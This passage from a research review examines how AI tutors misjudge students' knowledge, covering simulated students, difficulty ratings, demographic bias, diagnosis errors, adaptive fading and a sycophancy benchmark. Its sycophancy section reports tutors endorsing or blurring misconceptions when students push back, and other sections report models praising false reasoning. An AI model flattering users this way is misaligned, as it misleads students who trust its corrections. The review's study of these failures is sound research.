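In the study's other experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next thought. After a student had said only "Two atoms", the model began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step," and reconstructed the whole problem. When a student asked for help by saying "Let's get the second hint", the model explained that each mole of glucose yields six moles of hydrogen, so the student should divide by six.

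Borchers and colleagues call this over-coherence. They measured it by comparing the meaning of each utterance with what came before it, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. The model's continuations were closer to the preceding context than the students' own by 0.22, and by 0.44 when the prompt contained more information. Length may explain part of this gap, since a long reply that restates the problem will resemble it. The examples are more persuasive than the measure. It is not surprising that a model that continues "Two atoms" with a full solution also predicts that the student will get the next step right, although the researchers did not test whether the two errors occur together.

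### Simulated students who know too much

Over-coherence matters because developers use language models to simulate students. Trainee teachers practise with these simulated students, and companies use them to train and test AI tutors without recruiting children. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox" in which developers train a model to be as capable as possible, then ask it to be partly ignorant.

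*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulations with real students. Models wrote the student's next message in online maths conversations between human tutors and middle-school students. Prompted models gave too many correct answers. When the real student had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a basic prompt made the same mistake only 2% of the time. The figure was 1% for GPT-5 mini, which reasoned before replying and was given the criteria for judging its messages. GPT-4.1 reached only 19% even with a summary of how the real student behaved in that conversation.

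GPT-4.1 also failed to match students' style. Given an example conversation to imitate, it wrote about eleven words per message, while real students wrote about four. In research cited in *StudentSim*, teachers found simulated students too attentive and emotionally flat.

In the work of Scarlatos and colleagues, a mismatch could be bad luck, since nobody can foresee every slip a child will make. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) avoided this problem in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* by studying simulated pupils with a written profile of their knowledge and misconceptions. They analysed 130 practice conversations between teachers and these pupils, in each of which human reviewers had found at least one departure from the profile. The most common departure was showing knowledge the pupil was not supposed to have, which accounted for 67% of departures in a third-grade subtraction task,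 55% in a fifth-grade science task and 37% in a first-grade addition task. In a further 8% to 12%, the pupil showed too much insight into its own thinking, for example by recognising a misconception it was meant to keep.

The researchers chose only conversations that contained a departure, so these percentages show the direction of the errors but not how often they occurred. In the addition task, at most about 44% of the departures made the pupil too able, so the errors were much less one-sided than in the other two tasks.

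Xu and colleagues then put the teachers' questions from some of these failures to five model set-ups. GPT-5.3, which had played the original pupils, broke the profile 62% of the time when given a subtraction question on its own, and 70% to 90% of the time when the earlier conversation was included. In the chemistry study, more context also made GPT-4.1 overestimate students more. But the failures Xu and colleagues used had all happened in the middle of conversations, so their method made it likely that GPT-5.3 would fail again in that setting. More capable models generally broke the profile less often. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason harder did not help, and it made the results slightly worse in longer conversations.

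A simulated student who can solve a problem without help will succeed even when the tutor gives too little, so a developer who relies on such students for testing may never discover that the tutor helps too little. This evidence points to a danger in testing, but it doesn't show that a tutor misjudges real children.

### Judging how hard a question is

A tutor can also overestimate students in general by rating questions as easier than students find them. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models over 4,000 exam questions with the correct answers and had them rate each question's difficulty. The questions came from the SAT, Cambridge English reading tests and the US medical licensing exam. The researchers compared the ratings with difficulty levels based on real candidates' results.

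The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The average across all models and exams was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. Agreement was better for SAT maths than for medicine, where many models scored close to zero.

A rank correlation, like AUC, does not measure whether ratings are too high or too low overall, so Li and colleagues looked at the spread of the ratings. The models used a narrow part of the scale and leaned towards "easy", which the researchers interpret as overestimating students. This supports the chemistry finding with far more data, but it has the same weakness. The ratings are numbers that the model outputs, so a tendency to output low numbers would look the same as underestimating the questions' difficulty.

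Telling the models to imagine a weak, average or strong student had erratic effects. Averaging the ratings from all versions of the prompt worked better, raising GPT-5 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1 to 0.51. Suppressing knowledge seems especially difficult for strong models. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) summarises research in which models answered questions as if they were in a particular school grade, and the most capable ones were especially poor at withholding knowledge.

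Models can judge relative difficulty to some extent. When Worden and colleagues asked models which of two maths problems students found harder, the models were right 64% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 80% on pairs that differed greatly in difficulty, but only 57% on pairs that were similar. That may be enough to put the topics of a course in a sensible order, but it is less useful for choosing the next exercise, because the candidates are usually similar in difficulty.

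### Differences between groups of students

The error may also differ between groups of students. Most research on group differences measures how models treat students and does not compare predictions with students' actual results, so it can show unequal treatment more easily than miscalibration.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gave four models invented profiles of Indian and American students and asked the models to explain the same science and maths problems to each student. The profiles did not include how well the student had done on any problem. The researchers scored the explanations by US school grade, using formulas based on word and sentence length. Every model gave simpler explanations to low-income students, and most also did so for students with disabilities. Most differences by race, caste and gender were not statistically significant. *LLMs are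 Biased Teachers* (2024), however, found significant differences by race and gender.

The largest gap, between the most and least privileged combinations of characteristics, was 2.55 grade levels. Single characteristics usually mattered much less. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.1 for wealthy Indian students and 10.7 for poor ones. Shorter words don't necessarily make the physics easier. But in one published example, the wealthy student's explanation reached the end of the solution, while the one for a poor, disabled student from a rural area used its whole length allowance on basic definitions and did not.

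If these models misjudged anyone, they underestimated disadvantaged students. The pattern is more complicated in feedback on writing. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 eighth-grade essays and changed only a sentence describing the writer. When that sentence said the student belonged to a racial minority, had a learning disability or was still learning English, the models often gave the same essay more praise and less substantive criticism. Tan and colleagues connect this with low expectations of the student, but the effect is like overrating the essay, because the student may conclude that it needs little work. Names associated with a particular race or gender had weaker and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

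Live tutoring may also be affected. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI tutors on the same simulated student, changing only the description of the student's background. First language and immigration background made more difference than gender or income to how the tutors taught, including how they recognised mistakes and broke problems into steps. The largest gaps were in physics. One tutor had been specially trained to teach, and it was more even-handed than the model it was built from in some respects and less so in others. The main results give the size of the differences but not their direction, so they don't show which students received better tutoring. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated students behave differently from real ones.

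Only one of these studies compared models' judgements of real students with an independent assessment. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 short answers in which ninth-graders in Hamburg explained why an astronaut in space can't hear a colleague shout until their helmets touch. An expert had rated each answer separately for its physics and for the quality of its language, ignoring spelling. Eleven automatic scorers, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, then rated the physics.

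All eleven scorers were more likely to underrate the physics when the language was weaker. For each point lost on a five-level language scale, the odds of an underestimate were between 1.3 and 3.9 times higher, though not every scorer's result was statistically significant. Well-written answers were not overrated as consistently. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the data cover only one question and 116 answers. Lowering every estimate by the same amount to correct a model's optimism would bring the average closer to the truth, but increase the error for a student who understands the physics and struggles to put it into words.

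## Diagnosis: judging a student's answers and reasoning

Diagnosis means working out from a student's answer or reasoning what is right, what is wrong and why. In the bracket exercise, the diagnosis for the student who wrote 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 is that they multiplied only the first term, perhaps because they think the 3 applies only to the 2x. The tutor's own solution to the equation gives no information about the student. A predicted 30% chance of success on the next equation shows that the student needs help, but not what kind.

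A model's knowledge of the correct solution can cause it to misread a student's work. In one school maths problem, a student drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint. When asked how many squares the student had drawn, a model answered nine, the number in a correct solution. The example comes from *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 image-reading models from 2025 on 2,030 pieces of students' handwritten work from ASSISTments. All 11 described work containing mistakes less accurately than correct work, by 6 to 10 percentage points among students solving the same problem.

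The gap remained after a researcher redrew 336 of the images cleanly, so messy handwriting doesn't explain it. In the four models that Lucy and colleagues examined more closely, 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of mistaken work matched what most successful students had done. The models seem partly to describe what a good answer would look like instead of the student's work. When asked directly about errors, though, they had no common bias, since some overlooked real errors and others reported errors that weren't there.

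Being able to solve a problem probably helps a model judge someone else's attempt at it. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to find the first wrong step in worked solutions, some of which were fully correct. On the harder problems, GPT-5 judged 70.5% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself and 24.6% when it couldn't. This gap may have another explanation, because both models were much better at approving correct solutions than at finding mistakes, and easy problems may have come with correct solutions more often.

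On the easier problems in the same study, GPT-5 got 97% of the answers right but located the first error in only 5% of faulty solutions. This result is less reliable than the previous one because the 5% figure is probably too low. In one faulty calculation of tan 315°, GPT-4 identified the same mistake as the human annotator but called it step 3. It got no credit because the answer key counts from zero and listed the mistake as step 2.

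A model that is good at noticing mistakes may also be bad at explaining them. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared five small open models. Mistral-7B was the best at noticing mistakes in a mixture of right and wrong answers, but the worst at choosing which of 55 misconceptions lay behind a mistake, with at most 25.5% correct. Qwen3.5-9B identified 54.5% of the misconceptions, although it was only average at noticing mistakes.

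Lee and colleagues also gave tutors either a correct diagnosis of the student's misconception or a deliberately wrong one. Which one the tutor received made hardly any difference to whether a simulated student could solve a new problem afterwards. This suggests that small models make little use of a diagnosis they are given. But GPT-5-mini played the students, and it may have been able to solve the new problem whatever the tutor said.

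### Valid but unexpected steps

In propositional logic, students derive a conclusion from given statements by applying fixed rules, such as "if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true". Because the rules are fixed, a program can list every valid next step in a proof. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) used this in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* to check how well language models judge steps that differ from the expert's.

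The study used 516 points that real students had reached in 32 proofs in an American university course. Each of seven models played a student and proposed a next step from every point. The model then gave feedback on its own step and labelled it optimal, valid but roundabout, or incorrect. It did this three times, each with a different amount of information about the expert's solution, which produced 10,836 pairs of solution and feedback.

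The models recognised optimal steps with F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.99. F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed cases and false positives. This task was relatively easy because the models were always given the expert's next step and could check whether the student's step matched it. They had more trouble when the student's step was different.

| Model | Valid but roundabout steps rejected as wrong | Wrong steps accepted as valid |
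|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral mostly erred by accepting wrong steps, which is consistent with the concern that models overestimate students. Llama rejected nearly everything unfamiliar, although its figures come from few cases. GPT-4.1 and o3 often made both kinds of error.

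More information about the solution hardly helped. The first version gave the model only the expert's next step. The second added the rule and the earlier lines that justified the step, and the third also added the feedback that the same model had written in the first version. These differences explained less than 1% of the variation in performance, while the choice of model explained over 95%. The extra information was always about the expert's route, which is little help in deciding whether a different route is valid, so Yasir and colleagues go too far in taking the result as a sign of limits in the models themselves.

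The rates may not apply to real students. A model that misapplies a rule when proposing a step will probably misapply it again when checking, so models may accept their own mistakes more readily than a student's. Each model also judged a different set of steps, so comparisons between models are rough. All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer models are much stronger at formal reasoning.

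The written feedback had similar problems. In one case, a simulated student started from "if not B, then not N" and derived "if B, then not N", calling it the contrapositive. The real contrapositive is "if N, then B". The model's feedback began "Great job recognizing" and praised the false reason. The derived statement does follow from other lines of the proof, so only the student's justification was wrong.

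### A second model as checker

One safeguard is to have a second model check the first one's feedback. Yasir, Tithi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verification Hurts*, using the same 516 proof states and models. In the first arrangement, a "tutor" that knew only the correct next step gave feedback to a simulated student, who could then revise. In the second, a "judge" with the full justification for that step reviewed the tutor's feedback and improved or replaced it. In the third, a "teacher" with the full justification gave unchecked feedback.

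With GPT-4.1 in every role, the student's step was right 43% of the time after the tutor's feedback, 61% after the teacher's and 75% after the judge's. With Gemini 1.5 Pro the figures were 74%, 79% and 73%, and with DeepSeek-R1 they were 77%, 84% and 80%. The harm in the paper's title is the drop of four to six points from teacher to judge in the two strongest models. Compared with the unchecked tutor's feedback, the judge's lowered accuracy by one point with Gemini and raised it by three with DeepSeek.

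A second check did little harm to feedback that was already good. The results suggest that a developer with a capable model and a full solution should give the solution to the model that writes the feedback. With weaker models, adding a checker improved the feedback beyond what the solution alone achieved.

These figures measure a simulated student's success, which also rises when feedback gives the answer away. Human raters found that the teacher's feedback did this most. In the other logic study, the judges often repeated mistakes from the feedback they were reviewing. The same model wrote and judged the feedback, so it probably missed many of the same errors in both roles.

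### The correct answer trap

A student working out (−8) − (−5) might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. That answer is right, but the same rule would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is 3. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) call the failure to detect flawed reasoning behind a right answer the "correct answer trap". A tutor that misses the flaw confirms the misconception, and any mastery estimate based on the answer goes up.

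The study covered 20,964 real responses to 15 multiple-choice questions on Eedi, each with the student's short explanation. Human experts had labelled 343 of the responses (1.6%) as right answers with flawed reasoning. Two questions, the subtraction above and finding A in A/10 = 9/15, produced 71% of these cases. In both, a common wrong method gives the right answer for the numbers used. Question writers could prevent many of these cases by choosing different numbers.

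In the paper, a T5-small model fine-tuned on Eedi responses detected 57% of the 61 cases in the test set. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model given only a prompt, detected 84%. Training on learner data therefore did not guarantee good diagnosis. The fine-tuned model had learned to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but this doesn't help it detect flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

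Gemini also misjudged about 6% of the students whose answers and reasoning were sound. Because the trap is rare, by the paper's estimate even this low rate produces about four false alarms for every real detection. Two Llama models detected about as many cases as Gemini but misjudged 32% and 45% of the students with sound answers and reasoning.

*The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela's follow-up, also let models mark an explanation as too brief to judge. BERT, another small fine-tuned model, detected 57%, and Gemma 4 26B, an open general-purpose model, detected 84%. These are the same two percentages as in the earlier study, but from different models. Gemini 3 Flash detected 70% and marked another 18% as needing clarification. With only 61 cases, Gemma's true rate could be anywhere from 72% to 91%.

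Gemma wrongly flagged 18% of the students whose reasoning was sound. Among 1,000 typical responses, it would find about 13 of the 16 hidden misconceptions and raise about 108 false alarms, about eight for each real detection. Few teachers would keep reading such a list. A chatbot tutor could instead ask the student to try (−5) − (−8), which would expose the faulty rule at once. Imran and Bulathwela consider false alarms harmless in this setting, because asking students to explain their reasoning is good teaching anyway. This is mostly right, though a student who faces extra questions after many correct answers may start to doubt sound reasoning. They generated follow-up questions for seven cases but haven't yet tried them on students.

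### Teachers' and models' feedback

Teachers appear to point out misconceptions more often than models do. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared the comments that instructors and three inexpensive models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) made when marking 3,041 answers that computer science students at a Spanish university gave to open-ended questions. Each model received the instructor's ideal answer.

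The models' marks agreed fairly well with the instructors', with correlations of 0.79 to 0.82. Qwen's marks were too high by 1.3 points out of 10, DeepSeek's were too low by about half a point, and Gemini's were close to neutral. The comments differed more than the marks.

| Share of comments | Instructors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a misconception, all answers | 15% | 5–7% |
| Flag a misconception, weakest answers | 31.5% | 5–7% |
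| Include praise, weakest answers | 23% | 47–57% |
| Suggest an improvement, weakest answers | 3% | 60–77% |

The models mostly listed what was missing and suggested adding it. This helps a student who forgot something, but not one who has misunderstood it. The instructors' feedback was also flawed, since they rarely told the weakest students how to improve.

Zhao, Jiao and Xu classified the comments by searching for words such as "incorrect", so a comment that explained a misconception in other words would not count. The instructors also wrote more than twice as much as the models, which gave those words more chances to appear. The true gap may be smaller, but length alone can't easily explain why instructors flagged misconceptions twice as often in the weakest answers as they did overall, while the models did not.

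### Sycophancy

A tutor can diagnose a mistake correctly and then abandon the diagnosis because the student objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The position paper *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that developers should test for sycophancy before a tutor reaches classrooms. It classes sycophancy as a safety problem because students trust tutors and often can't check what they are told.

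The test contains 360 misconceptions from six subjects. A scripted student states one, the tutor replies, and the student then pushes back by raising an advanced context in which the claim might hold, citing an authority ("My notes say..."), or appealing to the tutor's sympathy ("Please don't tell me I'm wrong again"). In 14.1% of 4,529 replies to this pushback, the tutor endorsed the misconception or made the correction less clear.

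| Type of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Emotional appeal | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The overall rate of sycophancy depends heavily on who judges the replies. The two models tested were also the judges. GPT-5.2 labeled under 3% of the replies sycophantic, and none of its own, while Claude labeled 14% sycophantic. The two researchers settled the 530 disagreements and judged 520 of those replies sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that neither model had labeled sycophantic and reclassified ten. If that rate held for all such replies, the total would be above 20%. However, the researchers were arguing that sycophancy is a serious problem, and independent raters might have been more lenient.

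The test also has no version in which the student asks again without pressure, so it can't show how much of the 14% the pressure caused. Each conversation has only two replies from the tutor, and Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that they did not measure harm to learning.

They also answer some objections to their position. They accept that a tutor may have good reason to follow a teacher's conventions and that blunt correction can discourage a student, and they do not count warmth or caution as sycophancy. The failure, in their view, is to validate or substantially blur a misconception the tutor ought to correct.

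### Students who are right for an unusual reason

This definition works well when the student is plainly wrong. In one test conversation, the student claimed that the solution to x² = 9 is x = 3 because √9 is 3. GPT-5.2 began to correct this, but when the student mentioned that in complex analysis one may choose a single branch of the square root, it conceded that "in those specific frames, x = 3 is the correct solution". x = −3 is still a solution, because choosing a branch only determines which number √9 stands for, and (−3)² is 9 either way. Claude maintained that both x = 3 and x = −3 are solutions.

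Suppose a student says that the angles of a triangle can add up to more than 180°, and defends the claim by pointing to triangles on a globe. The student is right about globes, so a good tutor would agree, then explain that the lesson is about flat surfaces. The scoring rules allow this, since a tutor may mention a special case as long as it still corrects the claim in its usual setting.

A harder case is when the tutor is wrong. To solve 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16, a student could add 2 to both sides and divide by 3 to get 2x + 4 = 6, without multiplying out the bracket. A tutor might reject this because it isn't the standard method, much as GPT-4.1 and o3 rejected about 40% of valid but roundabout logic steps. If the student objects, the tutor should accept the method, so reversing a judgement under pressure is a fault only if the first judgement was correct.

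In Kasneci and Kasneci's test of sycophancy, the student is always wrong, so a tutor that never conceded anything would get a perfect score. A fairer test would include students who object and are right. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests of error detection. Giving five models more of the conversation made them call more answers wrong, which raised all five scores on two datasets that contained only wrong answers but lowered them all on a dataset in which 75% of answers were right.

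### Formal checkers and reference solutions

Software can prevent many of these errors in subjects with strict rules. The program that supplied the correct labels in the logic studies could make the same judgements in a real tutor. Yasir and colleagues recommend having the program diagnose each step and the language model handle the conversation. Algebra software could likewise confirm that 2x + 4 = 6 is a valid step in the bracket equation and that 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 is not. The tutor could also use the checker's results to decide whether to change its judgement when a student disagrees.

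The checker has to examine reasons as well as answers, or it will miss faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer (the correct answer trap). The logic program does this by requiring the right rule and the right earlier lines for each step. But a program that can detect a wrong step may not be able to identify why the student took it. No such program exists for most essays or for explanations in everyday language.

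Reference solutions work in more subjects but are less dependable. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a model judged partial progress poorly without a reference solution or marking scheme, especially on problems it had difficulty solving itself. In the Eedi follow-up, a description of the expected reasoning reduced the share of students with sound reasoning whom Gemma wrongly flagged from 25% to 18%, but it didn't help the model find more misconceptions.

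A reference solution can also mislead a model. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), giving models a correct solution brought their marks closer to human marks. When the researchers supplied a false solution instead, the models gave some correct answers almost no marks because they differed from it. A student with a valid but unusual method runs a similar risk when the tutor has only one correct solution. Using several reference solutions may reduce that risk. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that models grading competition proofs in a single pass gave weak proofs too much credit, and that grading in several steps against a set of reference solutions worked substantially better.

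## Fading: deciding when to withdraw support

To withdraw help at the right time, a tutor has to judge correctly whether the student is succeeding. In one of the logic studies, several models often accepted wrong steps as valid. A tutor that makes this mistake may withdraw help while the student still needs it.

### The contingent shift rule

The usual rule for when to give more or less help comes from research on human tutors. In 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton compared four ways of teaching young children a difficult construction task. Children did best with adults who gave more help after a failure and less after a success. Researchers now call this the contingent shift rule.

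*Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes the rule in more detail. When a learner is in trouble, the tutor helps at once. If that doesn't work, the tutor gives more explicit help, and after about three attempts gives the answer or demonstrates the step. After each success, the tutor lowers the level of help. A learner who needed a lot of help with one problem may get a little unrequested help with the next.

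Wood and Wood built the rule into QUADRATIC, a program that taught algebra to 14- and 15-year-olds. It had five levels of hint, from general feedback to a demonstration of the next step. After a level 3 hint, the program would next offer level 2 if the pupil made a correct move, or level 4 if the pupil asked for more help. It could adapt with hardly any learner model because it needed only the last hint level and the pupil's next action. It could, however, determine with certainty whether a move was correct.

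A human tutor can also see whether a silent pupil is thinking, confused or resting. QUADRATIC couldn't, so it gave hints only on request. Wood and Wood recognised that this could disadvantage weaker pupils, who may not notice that they need help or may be reluctant to ask. Among the 20 pupils with less prior knowledge in their study of 42, those who tended to ask for help instead of risking an error learned more. A chatbot that waits for questions also leaves it to students to notice that they need help and ask for it.

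The rule compares what a learner can do unaided with how much help they get, and its recommendation can conflict with what their test scores suggest. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do teaching work, includes a case of this conflict in which two learners attempt the same six-step procedure. Avery fails the two hardest steps while the tutor reduces help to almost nothing. Blair succeeds at every step before any help arrives, but the tutor keeps giving heavy help. A week later, Avery scores 5 out of 6 and Blair scores 3. An AI system that goes by the scores will give Blair more help and Avery less, but the rule requires the opposite. The benchmark accepts only the rule's answer, although a teacher might reasonably wonder how Avery did so well with so little help.

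### Giving less help without fading

A tutor that gives very little help is not necessarily fading its support. A chatbot instructed never to reveal the answer treats a student who has failed five times the same as one who has just started. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee et al., 2026) reviews programming tutors of this kind. One withholds the solution, another withholds runnable code, and each keeps to the limit its designers set in advance.

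Tutors that only ask questions have the same limitation, because they can reword a question but can't make it easier. Students may also avoid restricted tutors. In a study that Hou and colleagues cite, half of 885 students switched off the restrictions when the software let them.

Fading on a fixed schedule isn't contingent on the student's performance. A course might show full solutions for two problems, leave out the last step in the next two, and keep removing steps until the student solves whole problems alone. Every student loses help at the same point, including those who have failed every step so far.

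*Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (2026) uses "scaffolding collapse" to describe tutors gradually abandoning guided questioning under sustained pressure from the student. This is closer to the reverse of premature fading. The paper describes a training method that makes collapse rarer and delays it, without making the tutor refuse much more often. Its stated aim is to prevent collapse, not to improve tutoring overall. A tutor that never gives in to pressure could still provide the same level of help throughout.

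### Adaptive and fixed fading before chatbots

Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) compared adaptive with fixed fading in a lesson on electrical circuits for 65 American high school students. Each problem had three steps. In the fixed version, the program worked out all three steps in the first two problems, then left one more step to the student every second problem. In the adaptive version, students first tried a step in the second problem. If they got it right, they solved one more step in the next problem, and if they got it wrong, they saw that step worked out again.

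On a test given immediately afterwards, the adaptive group averaged 95 on familiar types of problem and the fixed group 87. Only students with lower grades benefited, averaging 95 with adaptive fading and 77 with fixed. Students with higher grades did equally well with either method, perhaps because their scores were already close to the maximum. Both groups did badly on problems with a new structure, though the adaptive group scored higher (20 against 7).

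The fixed schedule probably withdrew help too early for some of the students with lower grades, so the 17-point gap is some of the more direct evidence that doing this harms learning. But the lower-grade group had only 29 students, and the two versions also differed in pace. The adaptive group started practising one problem earlier and saw about 10 worked steps instead of 12. A cleaner experiment would have given each student in the comparison group the schedule that the adaptive version had set for another student.

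Alexander Renkl and colleagues studied fading in the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, an intelligent tutoring system. Students saw worked answers and had to name the geometrical principle behind each one. The adaptive version used knowledge tracing to remove worked answers as students got better at naming the principles. *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving* (Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues, 2011) summarises a laboratory experiment with 57 German students. One group had adaptive fading, one had fixed fading and one had no worked answers. The adaptive group outperformed the other two combined by 0.49 standard deviations immediately and 0.59 after a week. The immediate result was significant only on a one-sided test.

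A classroom experiment with 51 American students also supported adaptive fading. *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, the project's summary of its studies by Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues, reports that adaptive fading beat ordinary problem solving by 0.96 standard deviations on a delayed test, though that comparison seems to include only 22 students. Neither account directly compares adaptive with fixed fading. Three of the project's four laboratory comparisons found no overall difference in test scores between fading without adaptation and ordinary problem solving.

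The 1978 experiment behind the contingent shift rule now looks weaker. It involved only 32 children, according to Hendrick's commentary *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication with 285 three-year-olds. Children who received contingent instruction did no better on their own afterwards than those who received demonstrations, spoken instructions or a mixture of the two. The tutors followed their instructions 69% of the time, compared with 70% in the original experiment, so careless tutoring is unlikely to explain the different result. FORRT's entry for the original paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*, lists no other replication.

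A null result with three-year-olds doesn't invalidate the experiments with teenagers, who were learning a series of related steps and had to take over more of them each time. But it is a reason not to assume that every departure from the rule will harm a student. Another classroom study, cited by Hou and colleagues, found that highly contingent support raised achievement only when teachers gave help infrequently.

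### How misread answers can end help too early

In the earlier example of Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student answered wrong, wrong, right and ended with a mastery estimate of 0.44, far below the threshold of 0.95. With the same settings (a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1), misjudged answers could cause support to be withdrawn too early.

Now suppose a hybrid tutor uses a language model to mark the answers before it updates the estimate. If the model accepts both wrong answers as correct, the system records three successes. The first raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.69. For the second, the calculation is:

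P′ = (0.69 × 0.9) / (0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

The learning step raises this to 0.92, and the third recorded success raises it to 0.98. The system then classes the skill as mastered and withdraws its help, although the student has answered correctly only once. It predicts an 89% chance of success on the next exercise, but would have predicted 51% if the answers had been marked correctly.

| What the system records | After answer 1 | After answer 2 | After answer 3 |
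|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, right (correct marking) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Right, wrong, right (first error missed) | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Wrong, right, right (second error missed) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Right, right, right (both errors missed) | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Wrong, wrong, right, starting from a prior of 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

Help would end here only if the model missed both errors. In the logic study, GPT-4.1 accepted 29% of wrong steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would miss two errors in a row about 8% of the time. But a student with a misconception often repeats the same error, and a model that misses it once will probably miss it again, so the true figure could be closer to 29%. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 71% of wrong steps, so it would miss two in a row at least 50% of the time. The models in the study were judging steps they had proposed themselves,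 so these rates are only a rough guide to how they would judge real students' work.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of overestimation. The tutor starts with a prior of 0.8, which is far too high, but marks the answers correctly and ends up at 0.53, not far above 0.44. Two correctly marked errors remove most of the initial overestimate. In this kind of system, an overly high prior is therefore much less dangerous than a failure to notice mistakes.

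A system can correct a wrong declaration of mastery if it keeps checking the skill. If the student gets the next exercise wrong and the system detects the error, the estimate falls from 0.98 to 0.89, and a second error lowers it to 0.55, so the system will soon restore its help. But if the system moves on to another topic at 0.95, it may not detect the problem until a later topic depends on the skill.

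### An experiment with a contingent tutor

Hou and colleagues tested fading in live conversations with a language model. They built CoMeT, a website where people solve short Python tasks with a chatbot. Its three tutors all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. One answered questions and wrote code on request. Another only asked questions. The third, the contingent tutor, gave more help when a learner didn't use it and less when they did.

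The researchers divided each task into the decisions that a program would depend on. In one task, for example, bus fares are higher "before 9am", so the learner has to decide what happens at exactly 9:00. The contingent tutor worked through these decisions with a short algorithm:

1. Mark as settled any decision that the learner's messages or work now cover.
2. If the learner has used the last piece of help, return to level 1.
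3. If the learner has asked something that has a plain answer, give it and leave the level unchanged.
4. Otherwise, choose an unsettled decision and help at the current level, then move up one level. Level 1 names the decision and points to where its answer can be found. Level 2 repeats the question with a specific hint. Level 3 works through a similar but smaller problem.
5. If the learner has not used the help after all three levels, make that decision for them, explain it and continue.

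Hou and colleagues call step 5 conceding a decision. Step 2 is the fading rule. It is more abrupt than QUADRATIC's, which lowered help one level at a time. The rule is weakest at judging whether the learner has used the help. The program first searched for patterns of words or code the researchers had written for each decision. If these were inconclusive, Claude gave a one-word judgement, and if that was unclear too, the program counted a sufficiently long message as success.

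The analysis covers the 131 adults who completed all three tasks, out of 162 who began. Each worked with every tutor once, in varying order.

| Measure | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Contingent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to build | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions in which the tutor's work went into the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
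| Sessions in which the tutor surrendered the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

The contingent tutor gave the full answer least often, and it frustrated learners less than the tutor that only asked questions. Learners reported putting about equal effort into their approach to the task with these two tutors, and less with the one that answered on request. This is a good result for a design that helps people without doing the task for them.

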